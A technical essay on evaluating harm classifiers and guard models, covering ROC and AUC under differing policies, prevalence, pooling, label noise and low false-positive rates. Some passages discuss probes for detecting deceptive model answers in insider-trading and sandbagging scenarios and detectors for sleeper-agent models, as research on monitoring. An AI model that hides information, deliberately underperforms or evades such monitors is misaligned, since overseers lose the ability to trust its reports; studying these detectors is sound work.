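Labels can be correct under the dataset's policy but wrong under the classifier's. Some policies differ in strictness, meaning how serious a text must be to count as harmful. If the classifier's scores rise steadily with severity, a new threshold may be enough to correct for this difference, as with the vague threats mentioned earlier.

Results from Qwen3Guard's two modes suggest that this is often one of the causes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 4B model's F1 on the Aegis dataset as 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode. On OpenAI Moderation it was 68.3% in strict mode and 80.7% in loose mode, and the pattern on ToxicChat was similar. Aegis has a stricter policy, so it needs a lower threshold. The Qwen team also found that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. They suggest that some dataset creators let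 borderline prompts through because they expect the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop them before they reach it.

Harsh and colleagues changed the strictness directly by moving the toxicity cut-off for RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard. We calculated the FPRs from the published precision and recall, and the AUCs from the equal-spread model.

| Cut-off for the label | Share labelled harmful | TPR | FPR | Estimated AUC |
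|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Qwen3Guard's verdicts were the same in all three rows. The FPR more than doubled because the labels of many fragments it flagged changed from harmful to benign, but the estimated AUC hardly changed. The change in strictness had almost the same effect as a change of threshold.

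*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts and responses into five tiers of severity and tested guard models under three definitions of harm. The strict definition counts everything above the lowest tier as harmful, which is half of the items. The loose one counts only the top two tiers, which is a quarter. The study chose a new threshold for each definition on separate validation data, so a badly placed default threshold can't explain the differences in results.

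Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 on prompts was 83.0% under the strict definition and 67.1% under the loose one. Much of this drop probably comes from prevalence. In the two-normal model, a classifier whose best F1 is 83% on an even split has a best F1 of about 72% when a quarter of the items are harmful, so worse ranking would account for only about 5 of the 16 points.

The results for responses are better evidence, because Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 rose from 69.2% to 79.5% as the definition became looser. The looser definition also halved the prevalence, which would have lowered the best possible F1 if the ROC curve had stayed the same. The curve must therefore have been higher under the loose definition, at least in places, unless the validation data led to a very poor threshold under the strict one. The responses and their scores were identical under both definitions, so the whole improvement came from the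 labels.

A stricter definition of harm lowers the curve when the classifier gives mild harm about the same scores as harmless text. Yin and colleagues measured how often guard models flag responses at four levels of severity. WildGuard flagged 6.5% at level 1, 50.0% at level 2, 86.0% at level 3 and 83.4% at level 4. On a dataset with equal numbers of responses at each level, WildGuard's TPR would be 56% if the policy counted all four levels as harmful and 73% if it counted level 1 as safe. Counting level 1 as safe would therefore move the operating point up by 17 points, and the FPR would hardly change because WildGuard flags so few of the level 1 responses added to the benign class.

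Policies differ on such cases. When Yin and colleagues trained their own model with level 1 responses as harmful examples, it did worse on other benchmarks, perhaps because those benchmarks treat such responses as safe.

The scores also don't always follow severity among the clearly harmful texts. Yin and colleagues used 279 queries, each with several responses of different severity. Depending on the guard model, the order of the "unsafe" probabilities did not match the order of severity for 56 to 80 of these queries. Changing the threshold cannot fully adapt such a model to a new level of strictness.

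Policies also differ in the kinds of harm they cover, and this can lower a curve much further. Llama Guard 4 has 14 hazard categories, none of which is profanity. In the tests by Harsh and colleagues, it flagged 12% of the prompts labelled as profanity, and its precision and recall imply that it also flagged 11% of the benign prompts. At that threshold it was barely better than chance at telling profanity from harmless text, although it caught 81% of the prompts about violence. A dataset consisting mostly of profanity would look extremely hard for Llama Guard 4 because the model was never meant to detect profanity.

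*Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guard models on particular platforms' published rules. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which few guard models were designed to detect. F1 also depends on the threshold, so the low score alone doesn't show that the ranking was poor. According to the documentation for the guard model *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), its categories encode "one deployment policy", and operators with a different policy should relabel the data as well as retune the model.

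### Easy and difficult benign items

We can divide a dataset's benign items into groups and compare all of the harmful items with each group in turn. The overall AUC is the average of the results, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{AUC}_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of benign items in group $k$. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.99 against easy benign items, such as recipes, and 0.75 against difficult ones, such as questions about how poisons work. Its overall AUC is 0.966 when 90% of the benign items are easy and 0.87 when half are. The harmful items are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of benign items.

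Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, measured a case where one group of benign items was extremely difficult to classify. They tested an early version of the Perspective API's toxicity classifier on 77,000 simple templated sentences, each containing one of 50 identity terms. When they compared non-toxic sentences containing the word "homosexual" with toxic sentences from the rest of the data, the AUC was only 0.43, which means the harmless sentences scored higher than the toxic ones more often than not.

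If the AUC against all other benign sentences were 0.99, a dataset would have an AUC of 0.93 if a tenth of its benign sentences contained this word, and 0.71 if half did. A later version of the classifier, trained with extra non-toxic examples, had an AUC of 0.91 for this group, which would raise the AUC to 0.95 for the dataset where half the benign sentences contained the word.

How difficult a benign prompt is depends on the classifier. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but Yin and colleagues report an F1 of 94.4% for WildGuard on the same dataset. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so that score means WildGuard wrongly flagged at most about 24 of the harmless prompts, or 10%. Adding XSTest's harmless prompts to another dataset would probably lower Llama-3.1-8B's curve much more than WildGuard's.

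Even ordinary prompts can be difficult for a classifier. In one experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), all the harmless examples used to train a guard model contained an alarming word. The model then gave scores close to 1 to between 7% and 11% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

### Datasets with only one class

Many well-known safety datasets, including six of Fomin's 17, contain only harmful items. We can't measure a classifier's false-positive rate on them, so to draw an ROC curve we have to add benign items from another source.

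The AUC depends heavily on where the borrowed benign items come from. Suppose the harmful items have a mean score of 2, as in dataset A, and every group of scores has a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.983 if the borrowed benign items have a mean score of −1, but only 0.760 if their mean is 1.

Borrowed benign items may also differ from the harmful ones in ways unrelated to harm. Harsh and colleagues took harmful prompts from four sources, including requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but all 35,938 of their benign prompts are web fragments from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier could do well on HarmBench by giving higher scores to anything that reads like a request to a chatbot. This would inflate its HarmBench curve and make a dataset with its own, better matched benign items look harder by comparison.

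*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reproduces a probe with a similar problem. Its training set pairs harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench with harmless ones from XSTest and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Adding harmful requests that the models had answered barely helped, because there were so few. For 14 of the 15 models, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples.

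F1 can't replace a curve on datasets with only harmful items. False alarms are impossible there, so precision is always 1, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1. Harsh and colleagues conclude that RealToxicityPrompts is the most challenging of their four sources partly because F1 was lower there. But it is the only source with benign items, so it is the only one where false alarms can lower F1. Qwen3Guard had a TPR of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.69 on RealToxicityPrompts. The same TPR on a harmful-only dataset would give an F1 of 0.89.

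We can still compare harmful-only datasets with one another by using the same benign items for all of them. At any given threshold, the datasets then have the same FPR, so we only need to compare their TPRs. For example, Qwen3Guard flagged all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, so StrongREJECT was harder for it at that threshold. If one dataset has the lower TPR at every threshold, its curve is never above the other's, whichever benign items we use. If the order changes between thresholds, the benign items determine the FPR at which the curves cross, and can determine which dataset has the higher AUC.

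### Pooled and separate curves

Pooling dataset A with a shifted copy lowered the AUC, and pooling can also lower it when the classifier ranks each dataset perfectly. Suppose all benign items score 0.1 and all harmful items score 0.3 in one dataset, and 0.6 and 0.8 in another of the same size. The AUC is 1 within each dataset, but in the pool the harmful items that score 0.3 rank below the benign items that score 0.6. If both datasets have the same mix of classes, this misranking affects a quarter of all pairs of one harmful and one benign item, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

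In general,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, \text{AUC}_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all harmful items that come from dataset $i$, $q_j$ is the share of all benign items that come from dataset $j$, and $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ compares the harmful items of $i$ with the benign items of $j$. Averaging the separate AUCs leaves out every term in which $i$ and $j$ differ. Sun and colleagues point out for this reason that an average of local AUCs is not the global AUC.

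Borkan and colleagues use the cross terms, such as the 0.43 for sentences containing "homosexual", to diagnose bias against groups of people. The classifier could easily tell toxic from non-toxic sentences when both contained the word, with an AUC of 0.98. In the opposite comparison, between toxic sentences with the word and non-toxic sentences from the rest of the data, the AUC was 1.0. Together, the three numbers show that the word itself raised the scores, and that a threshold suited to the rest of the data would produce many false alarms on sentences with the word.

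They also compare benign items with other benign items, which reveals a shift before it is large enough to make benign items outscore harmful ones. We can do the same with two datasets. If their benign items get similar scores, a benign item from one should outscore a benign item from the other about half the time. In the worked example, B's benign items outscore A's 96% of the time, a clear sign that the two datasets need different thresholds.

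Pooling can also make a poor classifier look good. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and 90% of the items in the first are harmful, compared with 10% in the second. The classifier ranks items at random within each dataset but gives every item in the first a higher score than any item in the second. The AUC is 0.5 on each dataset but 0.90 on the pool, because most harmful items come from the first dataset and most benign ones from the second.

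We therefore need separate curves to find out which dataset is harder. The pooled curve instead shows how well a single threshold could work on all the datasets together, which might matter more to a company that has to use one threshold for several products.

### When prevalence matters

In the first section, copying the benign prompts nine times changed accuracy and precision but not the ROC curve, because the mix of items within each class stayed the same. In practice, prevalence seldom changes alone. People who add benign items to make a dataset more realistic usually take them from a new source, which changes the mix of easy and difficult ones. Moving the label cut-off, as Harsh and colleagues did, changes the prevalence and the contents of both classes. At their highest cut-off, 61% of the harmful prompts came from the three harmful-only sources, compared with 27% at the default.

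Prevalence can affect the curve through label errors, even with the same kinds of items and equally careful annotators. Suppose annotators give the wrong label to 5% of harmful items and 5% of benign ones. On an evenly split dataset, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05, and a clean AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.905. If only 10% of the items are harmful, mislabelled benign items make up 32% of everything labelled harmful, and the AUC falls to 0.80. A sample of real traffic can therefore have a much lower curve than a balanced benchmark, even if its content is no harder.

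## Does the difficulty lie in the dataset or in the classifier?

A lower ROC curve on one dataset than on another shows that a particular classifier, with its particular training, ranks the first dataset less well. The same dataset may be easy for a different classifier. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models on 2,275 prompts about finance, medicine and law, many of which hide a harmful request behind technical terms. One asks how to obscure "haircuts" (reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk). ShieldGemma had an F1 of 17.3% on these prompts and 79.2% on OpenAI Moderation, while WildGuard had 84.4% and 72.0%. Judged by F1, the specialist dataset was much harder than OpenAI Moderation for ShieldGemma but easier for WildGuard. Default thresholds may explain part of this reversal, but ShieldGemma's narrow policy probably matters too.

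To learn more about the dataset itself, we can train a classifier on it, test several classifiers, estimate the best possible AUC, or check whether the original classifier's probabilities are still calibrated on that dataset.

### Training on the target data

Suppose a classifier trained on dataset A scores 90 on A but only 75 on B. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, split such a drop into two parts:

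$$SS - ST = (TT - ST) + (SS - TT)$$

$SS$ is the score of a classifier trained and tested on the source dataset, A. $ST$ is the same classifier's score on the target dataset, B. $TT$ is the score of a classifier trained and tested on B. Suppose $SS$ is 90 and $ST$ is 75, a drop of 15 points. If $TT$ is 80, only 5 of those points come from poor transfer, and the other 10 remain even when the classifier trains on B. If $TT$ is 70, the classifier from A does better on B than one trained there, so poor transfer doesn't explain the drop.

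Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 such shifts across seven language tasks, none of them safety classification. They found that a large drop often came from moving to a harder dataset. Fomin's fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 is closer to the first part of the formula, $TT - ST$, because it comes from comparing probes trained on the datasets under test with probes that weren't.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) give an example where most of the difficulty came from transfer. They trained a probe on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B to detect deceptive answers in simple role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has hidden its use of inside information and must say whether it used any. In Insider Trading Report, it decides whether to admit this in a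 report. In Sandbagging, it has instructions to deliberately do badly on some tasks.

The probe's AUC was 0.874 on Confirm and 0.706 on Report, the two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on Sandbagging. In five-fold cross-validation, probes trained on the target datasets themselves reached 0.936 and 0.950 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on Sandbagging. These probes used only the 100 directions of the internal state along which the role-playing data varied most, while the original probe used the whole state. The gap between the two insider-trading datasets shrank from 0.168 to 0.014, so almost none of Report's extra difficulty came from the dataset.

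The role-playing data contained most of the information the probe needed. Yoo and Skapars used target labels to select 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, but fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing examples. The AUC rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. The original probe had relied on other directions. One that it weighted heavily seems to track blunt denials, such as an explicit "No", which may be a good sign of lying only in the role-plays.

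A high score after training on the target dataset can be misleading, because the probe may learn a shortcut that works only in that dataset. In Sandbagging, for instance, it might recognise which tasks the model was instructed to fail. A low score can also be misleading, because the classifier may have had too little training data. Calderon and colleagues avoid this by giving every domain in a task the same amount of training data. Yoo and Skapars had 122 usable responses for Confirm, 255 for Report and 621 for Sandbagging. Sandbagging had the lowest AUC despite having the most data, so some of its difficulty is probably real, at least for this kind of probe.

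Guard models show the same effect. Choi and colleagues trained their own, also called ExpGuard, with and without 19,907 specialist examples. Adding the examples raised F1 on their test prompts from 85.3% to 93.3%, but raised the average on six public benchmarks only from 85.1% to 85.7%. However, the specialist training and test prompts came from the same procedure. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts from lists of technical terms and sentence templates, and the benign ones from Wikipedia articles. ExpGuard may have learned to tell these two styles apart as well as learning about finance or law.

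Training on the target dataset shows how hard it is for a family of classifiers, such as all linear probes on one layer. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines difficulty this way, by how many bits of information about the labels a given family of models can extract from the inputs. A dataset is at least as easy for a larger family that includes the first. A nonlinear probe or a probe on another layer might therefore score higher than 0.869 on Sandbagging.

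### Trying several classifiers

If many different classifiers rank a dataset badly, the problem is less likely to be specific to one classifier. Choi and colleagues apply this principle to individual items, using Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and two versions of Aegis-Guard. An item is easy if all four classify it correctly, medium if one or two fail, and hard if three or four fail.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
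|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 61.49% | 24.13% | 14.37% |
| Training prompts | 61.40% | 31.01% | 7.59% |

The test set has almost twice the training set's share of hard prompts but the same share of easy ones. Its prompts are also all about finance, medicine or law, whereas about 65% of the training examples come from general sources.

A bigger problem is that the grades count verdicts at default thresholds. The two versions of Aegis-Guard were trained from the same model on the same dataset, but the "defensive" version treats borderline content as unsafe and the "permissive" version treats it as safe. Their F1 scores on the test prompts were 82.9% and 70.5%. When the permissive version misses a borderline prompt, the miss may reflect its policy more than the prompt's difficulty.

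The effect on the grades can be large. Suppose four classifiers each have a $d'$ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the mean scores of harmful and harmless items, and they make mistakes independently. About 1.4% of items would be hard. On a second dataset, where all scores are 2 standard deviations lower but the thresholds are the same, about 44% would be hard if half of the items are harmful. Each classifier has an AUC of 0.921 on both datasets.

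We could instead grade items by rank, which requires no threshold. For each item, DeLong's method already computes the share of items of the opposite kind that the classifier ranks correctly against it. We average each item's shares across the classifiers and call the items with the lowest averages hard. Among the ten invented prompts, the harassment request and the forged prescription get different verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 but the same rank-based grade of 0.8.

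The average grade of a dataset's harmful items equals the classifiers' mean AUC on that dataset, so we can use the grades to compare datasets as well as items. But each grade depends on the other items in the dataset, so adding difficult benign prompts would make the harmful ones look harder.

Agreement between classifiers is also weaker evidence when they have a common origin. Aegis-Guard is a fine-tuned version of the original Llama Guard, so three of the four graders are related. The graders may also all disagree with a label because it is doubtful. One prompt in the ExpGuard data asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds. It is labelled harmful, although Choi and colleagues note that the practice isn't always illegal. If three guard models classified it as safe, it would be graded as hard, even though the models may be right.

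### The best AUC any classifier could reach

Some items have no certain label. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an item's label is "harmful", for instance the share of a very large panel of annotators who would choose that label. No classifier can rank the items better than by $\eta$ itself. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, study how to estimate the AUC of this ideal ranking, which is

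$$\text{AUC}^* = 1 - \frac{E\left[\min\{\eta(1-\eta'),\ \eta'(1-\eta)\}\right]}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\eta'$ belong to two items drawn at random and $\pi$ is the prevalence. The chance that the first is harmful and the second benign is $\eta(1-\eta')$, and the chance of the reverse is $\eta'(1-\eta)$. A ranking has to put one of them on top. The ideal ranking bets on the likelier order, so it is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities. The denominator is the chance that two random items have different labels, because only such pairs count towards an AUC.

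For example, suppose that $\eta$ is 0.9 for half of the items and 0.1 for the rest. If both items in a pair come from the same half, the smaller probability is 0.09. If they come from different halves, it is 0.01. The average is 0.05 and the denominator is 0.5, so the best possible AUC is 0.90. A classifier with an AUC of 0.88 could therefore improve by at most 0.02 on this dataset, compared with 0.12 on a dataset whose labels are certain.

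To estimate the best AUC, Ushio and colleagues average the formula over all pairs of items, using a "soft label" for each item in place of $\eta$. They prove that when the soft labels are exact and the prevalence is known, an estimate from 1,000 items, half of them harmful, is within 0.12 of the truth with 95% probability. With 10,000 items, it is within 0.04. The typical error is much smaller than these bounds. In a simulation with 10,000 items and a true best AUC of 0.760, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0014.

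Getting exact soft labels is the difficult part. With one annotator per item, every soft label is 0 or 1, and the formula always gives a best AUC of 1. With three annotators who label everything by tossing a coin, it gives about 0.81 in a large sample, although the true value is 0.5. Few safety datasets have enough annotators per item to avoid this bias. Using a language model's probabilities instead is not easy either, since *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes producing good soft labels with such models as still a challenge.

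Ushio and colleagues propose a way to correct soft labels that are distorted but still in the right order, using one additional ordinary label per item. They sort the items by soft label, then use isotonic regression to find the never-decreasing sequence of values closest to the ordinary labels. These values replace the soft labels.

They tested this on 10,000 artificial items with a prevalence of 20% and a true best AUC of 0.977. The distortions were equivalent to a temperature of 1.5, which makes the soft labels underconfident, and one of 0.5, which makes them overconfident. The repaired labels gave estimates close to 0.977, while the unrepaired labels gave errors about ten times the width of the confidence interval. Temperature doesn't change a classifier's own AUC, but it changes this estimate because the formula treats the soft labels as probabilities.

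The repair depends heavily on the soft labels ranking the items correctly. When Ushio and colleagues added noise that reversed up to 2.4% of pairs, the estimates stayed close to the true value. With 4.9% or more reversed, none of their 95% intervals contained it. A correct ranking is hard to obtain, because anyone who had one would already have the best possible classifier. In effect, the method treats the soft labels as scores and reports the AUC they achieve against the ordinary labels, after replacing any dents in the ROC curve with straight lines. If the soft labels come from a guard model, the "best possible" AUC mostly measures how well that guard model ranks the items. Soft labels from a panel of experts would be more informative, if the experts judge the items better than any classifier does.

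Ushio and colleagues also used six real datasets, covering images, logical relations between sentences, and conference reviews, but none on safety. Nobody knows the true best AUC for real data, so they checked the estimators by adding random label errors. Errors at a known rate lower the best AUC by a predictable amount, much as in the previous section's formula for wrong labels, and a good estimator's estimates should fall by about the same amount.

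Even an exact value for the best possible AUC would measure only how ambiguous the labels are. If a dataset's requests were written in a cipher, and everyone agreed on the labels after decoding them, that AUC would be 1, but a guard model that couldn't read the cipher might do no better than chance.

### The curve that the probabilities predict

Medical researchers face a similar question when a risk-prediction model does worse at a new hospital. The new patients may be harder to tell apart, or the model's probabilities may be wrong for them. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) separates these causes by drawing the ROC curve we should expect if the probabilities were right.

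The method ignores the labels at first. An item with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a harmful item and 0.2 of a benign one. If $p_i$ is the probability for item $i$, the expected rates at a threshold $t$ are

$$\text{TPR}_m(t) = \frac{\sum_{p_i > t} p_i}{\sum_i p_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{FPR}_m(t) = \frac{\sum_{p_i > t} (1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

The scores of the ten invented prompts add up to 4.42, so we would expect 4.42 harmful prompts and 5.58 benign ones. The four scores above 0.5 add up to 3.34, so the expected TPR at that threshold is 3.34/4.42, or 0.76, and the expected FPR is 0.66/5.58, or 0.12. The actual rates were 0.6 and 0.2. The area under the model-based curve is 0.90, compared with an actual AUC of 0.84, though ten prompts are far too few to draw conclusions from the difference.

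Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain the method using an invented model with one predictor, $X$, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds of the outcome equal $X$, the model's probabilities are exactly right, and its AUC is 0.740. They then apply the same model to four new populations.

| New population | Actual AUC | Model-based AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.740 | 0.740 |
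| $X$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| True log-odds are $X/2$ | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The second and third populations have the same actual AUC for different reasons. In the second, more cases are borderline, and the model correctly gives them probabilities nearer to 0.5, so both curves fall together. In the third, the model gives the same spread of probabilities as before but is now overconfident. When it predicts 90%, the true figure is 75%, so only the actual curve falls. In the fourth population, the change in the mix of cases lowers the AUC from 0.740 to 0.641, and the wrong probabilities lower it further to 0.584.

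The 2020 preprint, *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, applies this to flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The researchers developed two models on 1,074 patients from one clinical trial and tested them on 832 from another. For flare-ups of any severity, the model-based curve stayed close to the original curve but the actual curve was lower, so the mix of patients did not explain the drop. For severe flare-ups, all three curves roughly agreed. But only 73 of the new patients had a severe flare-up, so the test could easily have missed a modest discrepancy.

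Agreement between the curves doesn't prove that the probabilities are right. In simulations where the predicted odds were all too high by the same factor, the two curves remained very close. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore also compare the average probability with the observed share of cases. To calculate p-values for both comparisons, they repeatedly draw random labels from the model's probabilities and record how large the discrepancies are by chance. On safety benchmarks, the average probability and the observed share will often differ simply because the benchmarks' creators chose different prevalences. Adding a constant to the log-odds can correct for this.

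The curves can also disagree when the ranking hasn't changed, because rescaling the probabilities can move the model-based curve. This is a serious problem with overconfident guard models. If a guard model gives nearly every item a score below 0.01 or above 0.99, its model-based AUC will be close to 1 on almost any dataset.

To compare two safety datasets, we would first have to correct the probabilities on one of them, for instance by isotonic regression, and then apply the same correction unchanged to the other. Refitting the correction on the second dataset could lead us to the wrong explanation for a fall in AUC. In the third population above, for example, a temperature of 2 would make the probabilities correct again and lower the model-based AUC to 0.641. The two curves would then agree, and we would wrongly attribute the fall to the mix of cases. Label errors in the second dataset can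 also make correct probabilities look wrong.

Even a correct result doesn't fully separate the dataset's effect on ranking quality from the classifier's. Suppose a guard model gives a score of 0.5 to every request in the cipher dataset, and half of the requests are harmful. Its probabilities are right on average and both curves lie on the diagonal, so the method attributes the poor ranking to the mix of cases. A classifier that could decode the cipher might rank the same requests perfectly.

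## What does the whole-curve comparison hide at low false-positive rates?

The AUC is the equally weighted average of the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. Few deployments could accept an FPR of even 10%, so most of the area comes from thresholds that few would use. A classifier can have the same AUC on two datasets but, at a realistic threshold, catch far more of the harm in one than in the other.

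### Equal areas, unequal detection

In dataset A, benign scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Dataset D has the same benign scores, but its harmful scores have a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. It might consist of requests that are all moderately suspicious, with none that are blatant. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores,

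$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

which is 0.921 for both datasets. The TPRs are very different.

| FPR | Threshold | TPR on A | TPR on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 7% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 98% | 99.9% |

At an FPR of 1%, the classifier catches five times as large a share of the harmful examples in A as in D. The threshold at that rate, 2.33, is a third of a standard deviation above the mean harmful score in A, but 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in D, where harmful scores vary less. The curves cross at an FPR of about 12%, and in the whole-curve comparison, D's small lead above that rate makes up for its large deficit below it.

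A high AUC doesn't guarantee good detection at low FPRs, because FPRs below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose a classifier scores 1% of benign prompts above every harmful prompt, and scores every harmful prompt above the other 99%. Its AUC is 0.99, but it detects no harmful prompts at any FPR below 1%.

### Why the left end matters when harm is rare

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on prevalence $\pi$ as well as on the two error rates:

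$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million prompts, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

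Catching every harmful prompt would raise precision only to 9%, but cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. A second classifier that uses more compute could easily check 10,890 prompts out of a million, but blocking nearly 10,000 legitimate requests might be unacceptable.

### From privacy attacks to alignment

The case for reporting performance at low FPRs separately came to AI alignment from privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that averages such as accuracy and AUC are poor measures of these attacks.

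Their main example is an attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on a record is low. They tried it on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members. It was always right on the 1% it rated least likely, because it was good at recognising pictures that were not in the training data. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

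Carlini and colleagues also imagine two attacks with the same accuracy of 50.05%. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. The second is practically useless, but the first is a serious breach of privacy, even though its AUC would still be barely above 0.5.

They recommend plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes and reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Privacy researchers have largely adopted this. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026) treats TPR at low FPRs as a primary measure and reports the full AUC only for reference.

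*PSA*, a LessWrong forum post by someone with a background in privacy research, urges the same change for classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in AI models, asking researchers to report TPRs at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It responds to an Anthropic blog post about detecting "sleeper agents", models that hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears. Nearly all the classifiers in that blog post had AUCs of 97% to 99%, so the AUC hardly distinguished them. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the plots below an FPR of 5%, but readers still couldn't see the TPR at 0.1%. A reply to *PSA* gave the TPRs at the three requested FPRs for Anthropic's classifiers.

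The analogy with privacy is imperfect because an attack that exposes 0.1% of people with certainty has succeeded, while a safety classifier that catches 0.1% of harmful prompts has mostly failed. Safety classifiers therefore need a high TPR as well as a low FPR. The low FPR matters mainly because harmful prompts are rare and false alarms are disruptive.

Some recent work on activation probes reports both kinds of measure. Tehabsim and colleagues do so for jailbreak detectors, and Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) do so for spam and dishonesty probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe with very few positive examples learns better from an equal number of negative examples or from all the negatives available, which numbered 1,750 for the Enron collection of emails and 340 for MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.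 They also tested the email probes on text messages, which were not in the training data.

The table shows the average effect of using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUCs.

| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
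| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives slightly raised the AUC on text messages but lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have chosen the worse method for a deployment with a strict FPR limit. These differences are small, and chance may explain some of them. The gain on MASK with 50 to 150 positives is a clearer example of an improvement that mostly doesn't show up in the AUC.

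### Measuring the left end

The simplest remedy is to report the TPR at a stated FPR. To compare datasets, we should choose that FPR in advance, preferably the highest one acceptable in deployment (the FPR budget). A single point can mislead if the curve is steep there, and at very low FPRs it depends on a handful of benign items, so it is better to report two or three points.

The partial AUC instead measures the area over a range of FPRs. For FPRs from 0 to $\beta$, it is

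$$\text{pAUC}(\beta) = \int_0^\beta \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

where $\text{TPR}(u)$ is the TPR at an FPR of $u$. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* also expresses it as a probability. It is the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one and that the benign item is among the top-scoring share $\beta$ of benign items.

With $\beta$ at 5%, the partial AUC is 0.024 for A and 0.011 for D. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the average TPR over the range, which is 48% for A and 22% for D. Another common way to make the numbers readable, written out in *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers*, is

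$$\text{standardised pAUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC} - \beta^2/2}{\beta - \beta^2/2}\right)$$

Here $\beta^2/2$ is the area under the diagonal and $\beta$ is the area under a perfect curve. Robin and colleagues note that the result is 0.5 for a classifier that cannot discriminate and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the range. It is 0.73 for dataset A and 0.60 for dataset D, even though their whole-curve AUCs are identical.

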